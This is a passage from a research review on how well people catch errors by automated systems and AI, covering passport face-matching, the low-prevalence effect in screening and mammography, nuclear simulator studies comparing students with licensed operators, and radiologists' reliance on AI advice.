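| Group | People | Average years at the passport office | Errors | Error rate relative to untrained people |
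|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | None | 52.4% | 1.00 |
| Review officers | 24 | 8.2 | 51.9% | 0.99 |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 4.3 | 30.9% | 0.59 |

The review officers' absolute error rate was almost the same as the untrained people's. Given the spread of individual scores, the true difference could be as large as about seven percentage points in either direction, but the data rule out a large professional advantage. Both groups scored slightly worse than someone would by always answering that there was no match, which was correct half the time.

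Longer service was not associated with better accuracy either. Among review officers, whose service ranged from two months to 26 years, the correlation between years of service and accuracy was −0.25, which was not significant. With 24 people, the data are compatible with at most a weak benefit from experience. Among the examiners, the correlation was zero. The examiners had spent about half as long at the passport office as the review officers, though two of them had more than 15 years of similar experience elsewhere.

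Earlier results in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) support the same conclusion, though the officers used no software. Passport officers who compared photographs with people in front of them accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. In separate tests, they did no better than students or the general population. Some officers were very accurate, but neither length of experience nor training explained why.

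These results indicate that something other than routine experience makes the examiners better, but they do not prove that it is specialist training. The passport office had no formal selection process for examiners, but people who were naturally good at comparing faces may have sought out the role or stayed in it. Examiners also discuss cases with colleagues, and other research has found that group decisions and feedback improve accuracy. A review officer who wrongly clears a fraudulent application may never find out, so reviewing 60 lists a day can provide a lot of repetition but almost no feedback. White and colleagues recommend selecting staff by testing how well they match faces. This could make a large difference, because individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%.

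The examiners' advantage varied by type of error. They were about 25 percentage points better than the others at recognising that a list contained no match. When the list did contain the applicant's face, they picked the wrong face about 20 points less often, but they were just as likely as untrained people to answer that nobody matched.

For fraud detection, overlooking the match is the most serious error because it lets the application through. An officer who picks the wrong face has still flagged the application, and someone would presumably investigate it. Even the specialists showed no measurable advantage in how often they would let a fraud pass unflagged. The multiplier of 0.59, which an analyst would naturally copy, would therefore be misleading in a model of missed fraud. It also comes from seven people, whose true average accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 53% and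 85%.

Everyone did so badly partly because the software is good at finding lookalikes. White and colleagues note that a search of a million photographs produces much more confusing candidates than a researcher could assemble by hand from a small collection. Better software could make the human's part harder, because it would leave people to decide the cases in which the faces are most alike.

Matches were still far more common in the test than in real work, appearing in half the lists. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer reviewing 60 lists a day would see a match about once every seven working days, even if every fraudulent application involved a duplicate that the software had listed. White and colleagues expect officers to perform substantially worse under those conditions than in the experiment.

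### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with laboratory volunteers who searched images for particular objects. Someone who finds nearly every target when half the images contain one will overlook many of the same targets when only one image in a hundred does.

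Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises two mechanisms. When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one, which reduces both correct detections and false alarms, and they give up sooner when they have found nothing. A 2019 review of baggage screening, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, cites eye-tracking evidence that people also look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Some misses may be slips, since people in one laboratory study caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

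The effect can be very large when targets are extremely rare. A smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items gave researchers data on targets far rarer than a laboratory session could include. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They missed the rarest items at about nine times the rate of the more common ones. The common and rare items were different objects, though, and players may have been less sure what the rare ones looked like.

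Training does not remove the low prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, report that experienced security professionals also fail to detect fake identity documents when these are rare. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (2022), novices and forensic trainees judged whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. Participants wrongly declared a match for 45% of non-matching pairs when half the pairs did not match, and for 70% when non-matching pairs were rare. The trainees did not differ significantly from the novices.

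Professional screeners can still be better at searching in general. Security Magazine reports a test in which students and US airport screeners looked for simple shapes. The students were 82% accurate and took under four seconds per image, while the screeners were 87% to 88% accurate and took more than six seconds. The screeners made about 30% fewer errors, perhaps partly because they took longer. The prevalence effect works partly by making people stop searching sooner, so it could reduce this advantage.

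### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

The most informative test with professionals compared the same cases at two levels of cancer prevalence. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported noticing that any particular case was a test. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

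| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed cancers 2.5 times as often in the clinic as in the laboratory. At least one of the six laboratory readers found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and all six found the same seven. False alarms fell in the clinic, as expected from the prevalence effect, but the fall was not statistically significant.

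The clinic differed from the laboratory session in more than prevalence. It had real patients and real workloads, and eight of its fourteen readers did not take part in the laboratory session. Evans and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when a patient's health depends on it. The pattern was the same among the six readers who took part in both phases.

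A signal detection calculation suggests that the radiologists were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, not just more cautious. By the discrimination formula that Berger and colleagues applied to AI advice, they scored about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If they had only demanded stronger evidence in the clinic, their score would have stayed the same, and they would have missed about 23% of cancers and wrongly flagged about 15% of healthy cases. They did worse on both counts. They may have searched less thoroughly, or interruptions and time pressure may have contributed. With only 50 cases of each kind, chance could also explain some of the gap.

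The mammograms had marks from computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that highlights suspicious areas. These marks did not prevent the misses. But the study did not compare readers with and without the marks, or record what happened when the software was wrong, so it did not test automation bias.

### When an AI seldom fails

Operators who check an AI's work are searching for its mistakes, as radiologists search for tumors. An experiment in which the AI is wrong in a quarter or half of cases resembles the laboratory session with mammograms, while a workplace in which it is wrong once in a thousand cases resembles the clinic. If the prevalence effect carries over, operators will miss a larger share of the AI's errors at work than they would in an experiment. An ordinary lay study would then tend to underestimate over-reliance at work, although expertise may lower the true rate.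 The effect on total risk also depends on how many errors there are to miss, and is calculated in a later section.

An AI's overall error rate can hide how rare each kind of error is. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. It flags 90 of the cancers and 5% of the 9,900 healthy scans, which makes 495 false alarms. A radiologist who follows its output meets these errors:

| AI output | Cases | Wrong | Share wrong |
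|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 585 | 495 | 85% |
| All-clear | 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% |

This radiologist will see false alarms constantly, but only about one in 940 all-clears will be false. The prevalence effect gives no reason to expect the radiologist to accept more of the false alarms, and long experience of them may lead the radiologist to reject more. The concern is the ten missed cancers, where the AI flags nothing and the radiologist already expects to find nothing. Missing a cancer in this way is an omission error, which no training reduced in Skitka's experiment with students.

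None of these experiments tests the prediction directly, because they vary how often a target appears rather than how often an AI is wrong. A direct test would give two groups of operators the same AI with the same mistakes, but make the mistakes common for one group and rare for the other. Jones and colleagues came closest when they varied a chatbot's record, but that record was only four answers long, far shorter than months of reliable service.

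The effect may well differ in size for AI errors. A radiologist searching a scan alone must decide when to stop, whereas one with an AI can stop when it reports nothing, and so might search even less. If the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's output, the AI can't influence that search, but the rarity of cancer still can. The multiplier of 2.5 from the mammogram study is therefore evidence that a correction could be large, but it can't be used as the correction itself.

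Evans and colleagues added 50 known cancers to a screening service's ordinary work over nine months, and White and colleagues suggest hiding known matches in officers' work in the same way. A hospital or agency could do this with known AI errors, provided that it intercepted the wrong decisions before they affected anyone. Keeping the errors rare would make the test slow. The 50 added cancers raised prevalence only from 0.3% to 1%, so the screening service must have read roughly 7,000 genuine cases in that time. If the AI's errors were ten times rarer than those cancers, a test with 50 added errors would take around ten times as many cases.

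## Nuclear simulator experiments with students and licensed operators

Researchers who want error rates for reactor operators mostly use full-scope simulators, which copy a plant's whole control room. A hospital can add test cases to radiologists' ordinary work, but researchers can't burst a pipe in a working reactor to see how the operators respond. Simulator studies are expensive because they take up operators' time and need experts to prepare the scenarios and classify the errors. The plant's owner also has to agree to release the data.

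The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory tested whether students could supply some of the missing data. In its Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP), students run a much simpler simulator, and licensed operators do the same tasks for comparison. In their 2022 paper on the programme, Park and colleagues describe it as a complement to full-scope studies, not a replacement. Students are easier to recruit in large numbers, and researchers can redesign a simple display, which is difficult in a full-scope simulator. In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) note that comparing novices with veterans also quantifies "experience", which methods of human reliability analysis often treat as a performance-influencing factor.

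The programme's eventual aim is to predict operators' error rates in a full control room from student data. In its simplest form, the prediction would be:

operator rate (full-scope simulator) = student rate (simple simulator) × *E* × *S*

*E* is the operators' error rate divided by the students' on the same simulator. *S* is the operators' error rate on the full-scope simulator divided by their error rate on the simple one. The formula saves work only if *E* and *S* stay roughly constant across tasks, so that researchers can measure them once and reuse them.

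### Two simple simulators and a full control room

Rancor, the simpler of SHEEP's two simulators, is a laptop program that shows a small reactor in three windows, with buttons and sliders for its pumps, valves and control rods. The Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS) has more systems, more screens and longer procedures. *An Experimental Analysis on the CNS Simulator Comparing Human Performance*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, describes the CNS as following the design of two Korean plants, Hanul 1 and 2. One person at a time runs either simulator, using paper procedures.

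Twenty operators and 20 students used Rancor, and another 16 operators and 16 students used the CNS. The operators worked at Korean nuclear plants. Those who used Rancor had between 3 and 36 years' experience, and all but one held a licence. The students came from the nuclear engineering department at Chosun University and had taken courses such as reactor theory and simulator operation. The students received about three hours of training on Rancor, and the operators received about two. The scenarios ranged from routine start-ups to emergencies such as a ruptured steam generator tube.

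The full-scope data come from HuREX, a Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute project that collected 165 records of licensed crews' regular training in digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019. For procedure-following tasks, SHEEP uses HuREX data from older analogue control rooms, because those crews also worked from paper. SHEEP also uses HuREX's definition of an error, which is broadly any departure from the expected action.

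### The gap between students and operators

The error and opportunity counts for all three simulators are from *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), a letter report for the NRC. The rates below come from dividing errors by opportunities.

| Group | Opportunities | Omissions | Commissions | All errors | Error rate |
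|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Rancor | 8,307 | 4 | 74 | 78 | 0.94% |
| Operators, Rancor | 8,368 | 16 | 38 | 54 | 0.65% |
| Students, CNS | 9,048 | 27 | 59 | 86 | 0.95% |
| Operators, CNS | 9,360 | 13 | 15 | 28 | 0.30% |
| Operators, full-scope (HuREX) | 31,962 | 131 | 58 | 189 | 0.59% |

Students made errors about 1.5 times as often as operators on Rancor and 3.2 times as often on the CNS, so no single conversion factor fits both simulators. Applying the Rancor ratio to the students' error rate on the CNS would predict an operator error rate of 0.65%, more than twice the true figure, though an overestimate is at least cautious. Applying the CNS ratio to the students' rate on Rancor would predict 0.30%, less than half the true figure. A later section covers the NRC's procedure for generalising data across such differences.

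In *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) found that students made significantly more errors than operators on both simulators (p = 0.046 for Rancor and 0.001 for the CNS). The effect of expertise also differed significantly between the simulators (p = 0.021). Their average error rates give student-to-operator ratios of 1.6 and 3.3, close to those from the pooled counts.

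The two sources differ on why the gap grew. In Yang and colleagues' averages, students' error rate was higher on the CNS (1.68%, against 0.95% on Rancor), while operators' rate barely changed (0.51% and 0.59%). In the pooled counts, students' rate barely changed and operators' rate was lower on the CNS. The results probably differ because the research group calculates a rate for each scenario before averaging, which gives short scenarios as much weight as long ones. For example, someone who makes one error in a 20-task scenario and one in a 180-task scenario has a pooled rate of 1% but an average rate of 2.8%.

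An earlier analysis, *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Simulator Complexity on Human Performance* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2021), compared 20 operators on Rancor with 16 on the CNS, apparently the same people, and reported a significantly higher error rate on the CNS. Depending on the analysis, operators therefore performed worse, no differently or better on the more complex simulator. The pooled counts match the usual definition of a human error probability, so they are the natural choice for a risk model. But the only results consistent across the analyses that include both students and operators are the size of the gap between the two groups and its growth on the CNS.

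The gap between students and operators is also less certain than it would be if the thousands of opportunities for error were independent, because errors cluster within people. The letter report lists every error in the CNS start-up scenario, which all 16 students and 16 operators performed. Students made 28 errors and operators made 5. Three students made 19 of the 28, and two of those three together made eight by repeatedly misreading the same pair of indicators. With 16 people in a group, recruiting two or three weaker students could noticeably change the ratio.

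The comparison also does not isolate the effect of complexity. The research team rated the two simulators as about equally familiar, but the CNS imitates a type of plant that exists in Korea, while Rancor resembles a type of small modular reactor that few operators anywhere have run. The operators' experience may have been more useful on the CNS. If so, the gap depends on how closely the task matches what the professionals already know, and a more complex but unfamiliar system might not widen it.

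### Which tasks separated them

The overall rates combine easy tasks with hard ones. On Rancor, for example, neither group made a single error in more than 2,000 comparisons of one reading with another. These are the rates for five kinds of task, with the counts in brackets:

| Task | Students, Rancor | Operators, Rancor | Students, CNS | Operators, CNS | Operators, full-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
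| Identifying the plant's overall status | No data | No data | 30% (9/30) | 0% (0/30) | 0.5% (1/197) |
| Checking an indicator | 0.4% (6/1,370) | 0% (0/1,417) | 1.3% (22/1,754) | 0.6% (10/1,786) | 0.2% (19/9,572) |
| Moving to the right step of a procedure | 0.9% (9/993) | 1.5% (15/982) | 0.9% (28/2,958) | 0.2% (6/3,038) | 5.6% (4/71) |
| Using a simple control, such as closing a valve | 0.1% (2/1,342) | 0.2% (2/1,323) | 0.9% (9/963) | 0.8% (8/1,041) | 1.3% (37/2,762) |
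| Controlling a changing process, such as cooling the reactor | 50% (22/44) | 35% (15/43) | 4% (5/118) | 0.8% (1/128) | 5% (29/556) |

The widest gap between students and operators was in identifying the plant's status, which means working out the plant's condition and needs from the available information. Students got this wrong in 9 of 30 attempts, and operators in none of 30. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but 30 attempts are too few to show that operators' true error rate is near zero. If it were almost 10%, they would still make no errors in 30 attempts about one time in twenty.

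Students and operators were almost equally good at using a simple control, which takes little more than finding the right button. Interpreting a plant's condition takes knowledge that students have only begun to acquire, and this skill is closer to what an operator would need to notice that an AI's diagnosis is wrong. If the pattern carries over, student experiments would exaggerate operators' errors most in judging diagnoses and least in carrying out simple instructions.

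In one row of the table, operators did worse than students: on Rancor, they more often made errors in moving from one step to the next. Nine of their 15 errors were skipped steps, compared with two of the students' nine. Across all tasks on Rancor, operators took fewer wrong actions than students but made four times as many omissions. The operators may have been working faster or relying on habits from other plants. On the CNS, students made more errors of both kinds than operators.

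### How the simulator changed the errors

The type of simulator affected both the number and the kind of errors people made. On Rancor, omissions made up 5% of the students' errors and 30% of the operators'. On the CNS, the shares were 31% and 46%. In full-scope simulators, omissions made up 69% of the operators' errors. Park and colleagues (2022) suggest that people have less to overlook in a simple system. They classify most commission errors on Rancor as rule violations. For example, two students and an operator moved on to the next step before the reactor had reached the level the procedure required.

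The simulator factor, *S*, varies greatly between tasks. Operators using simple controls made errors about nine times as often in full-scope simulators as on Rancor, but when controlling a changing process they made errors about one-seventh as often. An analyst who measured *S* on one of these tasks and applied it to the other would be wrong by a factor of about 60. This is nearly as large as the seventyfold range in error rates that German plants recorded across maintenance jobs.

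Using the students' CNS error rates uncorrected would not reliably be cautious either. The students' error rate is about 60 times that of operators on full-scope simulators for identifying plant status, but it is lower for simple controls (0.9% compared with 1.3%). Full-scope simulators have far more buttons, and crews use them under different conditions, so the lower rate doesn't mean students are better at pressing buttons.

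Some errors can't occur when one person works alone, so an experiment with a single student can't measure how often they happen. In the full-scope data, 84 of the 189 errors (44%) came from telling colleagues what to check or do, or from notifying other people or making requests of them. The most common kind was a supervisor's mistake in directing someone to operate a control.

### Correcting one's own mistakes

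SHEEP counts errors even if people later correct them, but the letter report also lists the corrected ones separately. On Rancor, students corrected 6 errors and operators 12. On the CNS, students corrected none and operators 3. Operators were therefore better at correcting errors as well as avoiding them, although both groups left most of their errors uncorrected.

The main count for Rancor seems to leave out some corrected errors, since 11 of the 18 corrected errors belong to types for which that count shows no errors. Adding the missing errors, or removing all the corrected ones, gives a student-to-operator ratio between about 1.3 and 1.7. For the CNS, the ratio rises from 3.2 to 3.6 if only uncorrected errors are counted. The gap between students and operators is wider on the CNS either way.

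Crews in digital full-scope control rooms corrected 15 of their 27 errors in gathering information, but 10 of their 77 errors in carrying out actions. Operators working alone on the CNS corrected 1 of 12 information-gathering errors and 1 of 9 action errors. Having a colleague may therefore help much more with correcting a misread indicator than a mistaken action, though the simulators differ too much for a firm comparison.

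### Automated and manual start-ups

The letter report also examines automation, using the three Rancor scenarios in which participants started up the reactor. In automatic mode, a participant set a target on a slider and pressed "Go", and the simulator moved the control rods. In manual mode, the participant chose a rod and moved it with arrow buttons while watching its position. In the remaining scenario, participants controlled the feedwater manually instead. Fifteen students and 15 operators performed each start-up.

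Park and colleagues marked each relevant task as automated or manual, and as containing an error or not. They then used logistic regression, which models the odds of an error, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

log(odds of error) = *a* + *b* × (1 if the task is automated, 0 if manual)

Park and colleagues report a "regression coefficient" for automation of 4.119 for students, 1.683 for operators and 2.651 for both together. These figures are almost certainly odds ratios, or *e* to the power *b*, although in a logistic regression the term normally means *b* itself. They interpret 4.119 as meaning that automated tasks had error probabilities 4.119 times those of manual ones. If 4.119 were *b*, automation would multiply students' odds of error by about 61, which is hard to believe because the correlation between automation and errors among students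 was only 0.094. With an odds ratio of 4.119, a student error rate of 1% on manual tasks would correspond to about 4% on automated ones.

Only the students' result and the combined result were statistically significant, and only at the 90% level, which is more lenient than the usual 95%. The letter report does not give exact p-values. If the students' p-value was between 0.05 and 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio would start at about 1 or slightly below and extend to at least 17. The operators' odds ratio of 1.683 would fall well inside that interval. The data are therefore too sparse to show that automation affected the two groups differently, even though only the students' result was significant.

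Even the fourfold figure may be a poor measure of the risk of an automated start-up, because manual control generally required more procedure steps. Suppose each kind of start-up produces one error on average, but the automated version has 4 tasks and the manual one has 12. The error rate per task is then 25% with automation and about 8% without it, a threefold difference, even though the average number of errors per start-up is the same.

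Park and colleagues attribute the students' result to divided attention. As the reactor's output rose, participants had to adjust bypass valves to keep the core temperature below 399°C, or the reactor would trip (shut itself down). Many students stopped watching the temperature once the rods were moving automatically. Park and colleagues suggest that enough expertise may prevent this, since they did not see the same tendency among operators.

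The study's own list of errors makes it doubtful that expertise protected people during the fully automatic start-up. Students made 12 errors and operators made 11. Three students checked the temperature late or not at all, and three operators checked it late. The error descriptions include a reactor trip for six operators and three students. These counts don't contradict the regression, which compares each group's automated tasks with its manual ones.

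The automation in these scenarios gave no advice and carried out the participant's instruction correctly. There was therefore no wrong recommendation to accept, and neither odds ratio measures over-reliance on AI. The closest parallel is the omission errors in the cockpit experiments. The start-ups are weak evidence that operators may attend less well to the rest of their work when an AI takes over part of it.

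### Students with more practice

If students catch up with operators after enough practice, researchers could train them first and reduce the need for a correction. In *An Experimental Investigation of Students’ Learning Effects*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) gave 16 nuclear engineering students four sessions on Rancor, about two weeks apart, with four scenarios in each. They compared the students' results with those of the operators in the earlier Rancor experiment.

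| | Error rate | Relative to operators | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, session 1 | 2.36% | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| Students, session 2 | 1.25% | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| Students, session 3 | 0.75% | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| Students, session 4 | 0.67% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Operators | 0.59% | 1.0 | 4.8 |

By the fourth session, the students' error rate was close to the operators', though they still took about a third longer on each task. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in errors from the second session onwards, but with so few students, the test could easily miss a real difference. In the second session, the students' error rate was still twice the operators'.

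The students had also practiced more on the simulator than the operators had. Over four sessions they completed 16 scenarios from a set of ten, so they must have repeated some, while each operator had completed six. Operators would probably have improved with repetition too. The study therefore shows that students can learn Rancor well enough to match operators who are fairly new to it, but not that a few weeks of practice can replace years in a control room. Nobody has repeated the study on the CNS, where the gap was wider.

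In their first session, the students had a puzzlingly high error rate of 2.36%, compared with 0.95% for students from the same department in the earlier experiment on the same simulator. This 2.5-fold difference between similar groups is larger than the gap between students and operators in the earlier experiment, so part of the measured effect of expertise on Rancor could depend on which students took part and how the researchers prepared them.

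Online participants would differ from operators more than either group of students does, because they usually have no coursework in the subject and only a few minutes of instruction. To convert a crowdworker's error rate into an operator's using SHEEP's ratios, an analyst would first need to convert it into a nuclear engineering student's, and SHEEP provides no data for that step.

### Matching the workload instead

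The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, a research project with the University of Central Florida, addresses the gap between novices and experts by changing the task. The researchers simplify the control room and its procedures until a novice faces the same type of mental work as an expert, and a similar amount of it. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, call this approach "equal but different", meaning that the mental demands should be equal even though the surroundings differ from a real control room.

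Lin and colleagues compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen simulator. Everyone did 12 steps. Four involved checking that an instrument was in the right state, four watching a reading for changes, and four finding and operating a control. Participants rated their workload on questionnaires, while sensors recorded their heart activity, brain waves, and brain oxygen and blood flow.

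About six in ten people in each group had overall ratings in the low range, and neither the average ratings nor the physical measurements differed significantly between the groups. Lin and colleagues conclude that novices can serve as models of expert operators. But the experts tended to report less workload, and on a more detailed questionnaire they gave significantly lower ratings for three kinds of mental demand. With only 18 experts, the study could easily have missed moderate differences in the other measures.

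Both groups in that comparison did the simplified tasks. The main claim for the method is that simplified work is as demanding for a novice as realistic work is for an expert. The closest test of that claim compares the students with 30 experts from a separate study, who worked through a 69-step emergency procedure on a different, analogue simulator. The students reported more frustration than the experts, and their brain waves changed much less, especially when they were watching for changes. The simulator, the procedure and the people all differed, so it is hard to tell how well the demands were matched.

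Lin and colleagues compare workload but not error rates, and the SHEEP experiments show that error rates can differ between groups even when workload does not differ significantly. Park and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between the 16 students and 16 operators who used the CNS, but the students made about three times as many errors. In the learning study, the students' workload ratings also did not differ significantly from the operators', but the students made errors four times as often in their first session.

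## Experiments with professionals alone

Error rates measured in professionals doing their own kind of work need no correction for expertise. Most such experiments on AI advice come from medicine, especially radiology, because scans are easy to show on a screen and a biopsy or a panel of specialists can supply the right answer. After wrong advice, the professionals made errors about as often as lay participants do online. But in the one study with counts detailed enough to check, the professionals had already made most of those errors before seeing the advice.

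### Wrong advice on X-rays, mammograms and brain scans

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment, tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

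The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of anyone's diagnoses. Radiologists rated advice labeled as coming from an AI lower in quality, but it influenced them as much as the same advice labeled as coming from a colleague. In the paired experiments, by contrast, Dutch civil servants and American security professionals gave an algorithm less weight than lay people did.

Gaube and colleagues report how many participants erred on both cases with wrong advice and how many erred on neither, so we can calculate an average error rate. Among radiologists, 27.5% erred on both and 28.3% on neither, so the other 44.2% must have erred on one. The average is 27.5% plus half of 44.2%, or about 50%. The same calculation gives 62% for the other physicians. When the advice was right, the error rates were roughly 10% for radiologists and 25% for the other physicians.

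Gaube and colleagues also conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice. Two cases per person are too few to show this. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, about a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to what happened.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with different levels of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each experience group.

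| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so experience mattered only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time, though their error rate was about 32% lower than the inexperienced group's.

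Everyone in both experiments had advice on every case, so neither can show how many of the errors people would have made anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) fills this gap. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, once with an AI and once without. When the AI raised a false alarm, these were the numbers of readings that still rated the scan as unremarkable:

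| Readers | Without the AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without the AI, the groups did equally well on these scans. The AI's false alarms raised the inexperienced readers' error rate from 37% to 77% but left the most experienced readers' rate unchanged. Experience therefore affected how readers handled the advice. This is closer to the results from the West Point cadets than to Berger and colleagues' data, in which more accurate people were no better at telling good advice from bad. But each group had only three readers, and these figures cover only false alarms.

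### Mistakes that radiologists and the AI share

The prostate cancer study by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, used a real AI model and recorded what radiologists thought before they saw its answer. Eight practicing radiologists each judged 75 MRI scans, saw the AI's verdict and gave a final judgement. They were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with the AI, which scored 69.3% by itself. Chen and colleagues blame under-reliance for the remaining gap. Their appendix has the counts needed to break down all 600 readings:

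| First judgement | AI advice | Readings | Final answer follows advice | Final answer goes against advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 307 | 304 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 109 | 29 | 80 |
| Right | Wrong | 72 | 8 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 112 | 112 | 0 |

The AI was wrong in 184 readings. The radiologists had already made the same mistake in 112 of them (61%), and their final answer agreed with the AI in 120 (65%). The advice therefore added only four percentage points, even though the 65% over-reliance rate looks as bad as any from an online participant pool.

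When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in 8 of 72 readings (11%), compared with 20% in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. They also switched less often when they were wrong and the AI was right (27% compared with 34%). In signal detection terms, their discrimination was 0.60 and their bias against advice was 0.92, compared with 0.43 and 0.63 in the ten datasets. The difference in discrimination could easily be due to chance. An analyst who had used the 20% figure to predict the radiologists' rate would have overestimated it by a factor of nearly two, which is a small error compared with others in this field.

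The eight radiologists also varied widely around their average. Two of them adopted the AI's answer in about 9% of their disagreements with it, and another did so in 75%.

The table shows that the radiologists and the AI tended to err on the same cases, so a radiologist is not an independent check on the AI. Before seeing any advice, the radiologists were wrong on 26% of the cases that the AI got right and 61% of those it got wrong. Both were wrong in 19% of readings, compared with about 11% if their errors had been independent. Errors that a researcher plants in a lay experiment may not overlap with the participants' own errors in this way.

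At least a month later, the same radiologists saw a summary of their own accuracy and the AI's in the first session, then read 100 scans with the AI's verdict visible from the start. Their final answers agreed with 68% of the AI's wrong verdicts, slightly more than before. On the 50 scans that appeared in both sessions, their accuracy with the AI was almost the same (65.7% and then 64.7%). Although the summary covered a session in which the AI had been more accurate than they were on average, they did not rate its accuracy higher after the second session (2.1 out of 5) than after the first (2.4).

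Chen and colleagues describe radiologists as better at catching the AI's false alarms than the cancers it missed. This seems true when measured by how often their overrides were correct. In the second session, radiologists were right 64% of the time when they rejected an alarm and 15% of the time when they rejected an all-clear. But a safety analyst needs the share of the AI's errors that people caught, and by that measure the order reverses. Radiologists caught 47% of the missed cancers and 29% of the false alarms. They let through about half of the AI's missed cancers in each session, though each had only four such cases.

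An earlier economics paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), offers an explanation of how professionals can give an AI too little weight and still be misled by it. The researchers hired 180 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The radiologists gave the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when the predictions were uncertain.

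To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. In simplified form, their model is:

log(odds of disease with AI) = *b* × log(odds from own reading) + *a* × log(strength of AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the disease were present than if it were absent, given what the radiologist already knows. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (*a* = 1) and their own reading (*b* = 1). The radiologists gave roughly the right weight to their own reading but too little to the AI's evidence (*a* < 1). They also wrongly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

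Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The AI's output is three times as likely if the patient has the disease as if the patient doesn't. If that evidence were entirely new, the odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the output only reflects the same shadow the radiologist has already noticed, it adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 75%. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight but forgets about the overlap arrives at 3 × √3, or 5.2 to 1, which is 84%, and so trusts the AI too little yet still raises the estimate too much.

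Agarwal and colleagues prove that AI assistance still improves diagnoses if people's only bias is to underweight it, but can make diagnoses worse if people ignore the overlap. The radiologists in their experiment also took longer with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

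### Physicians using language models

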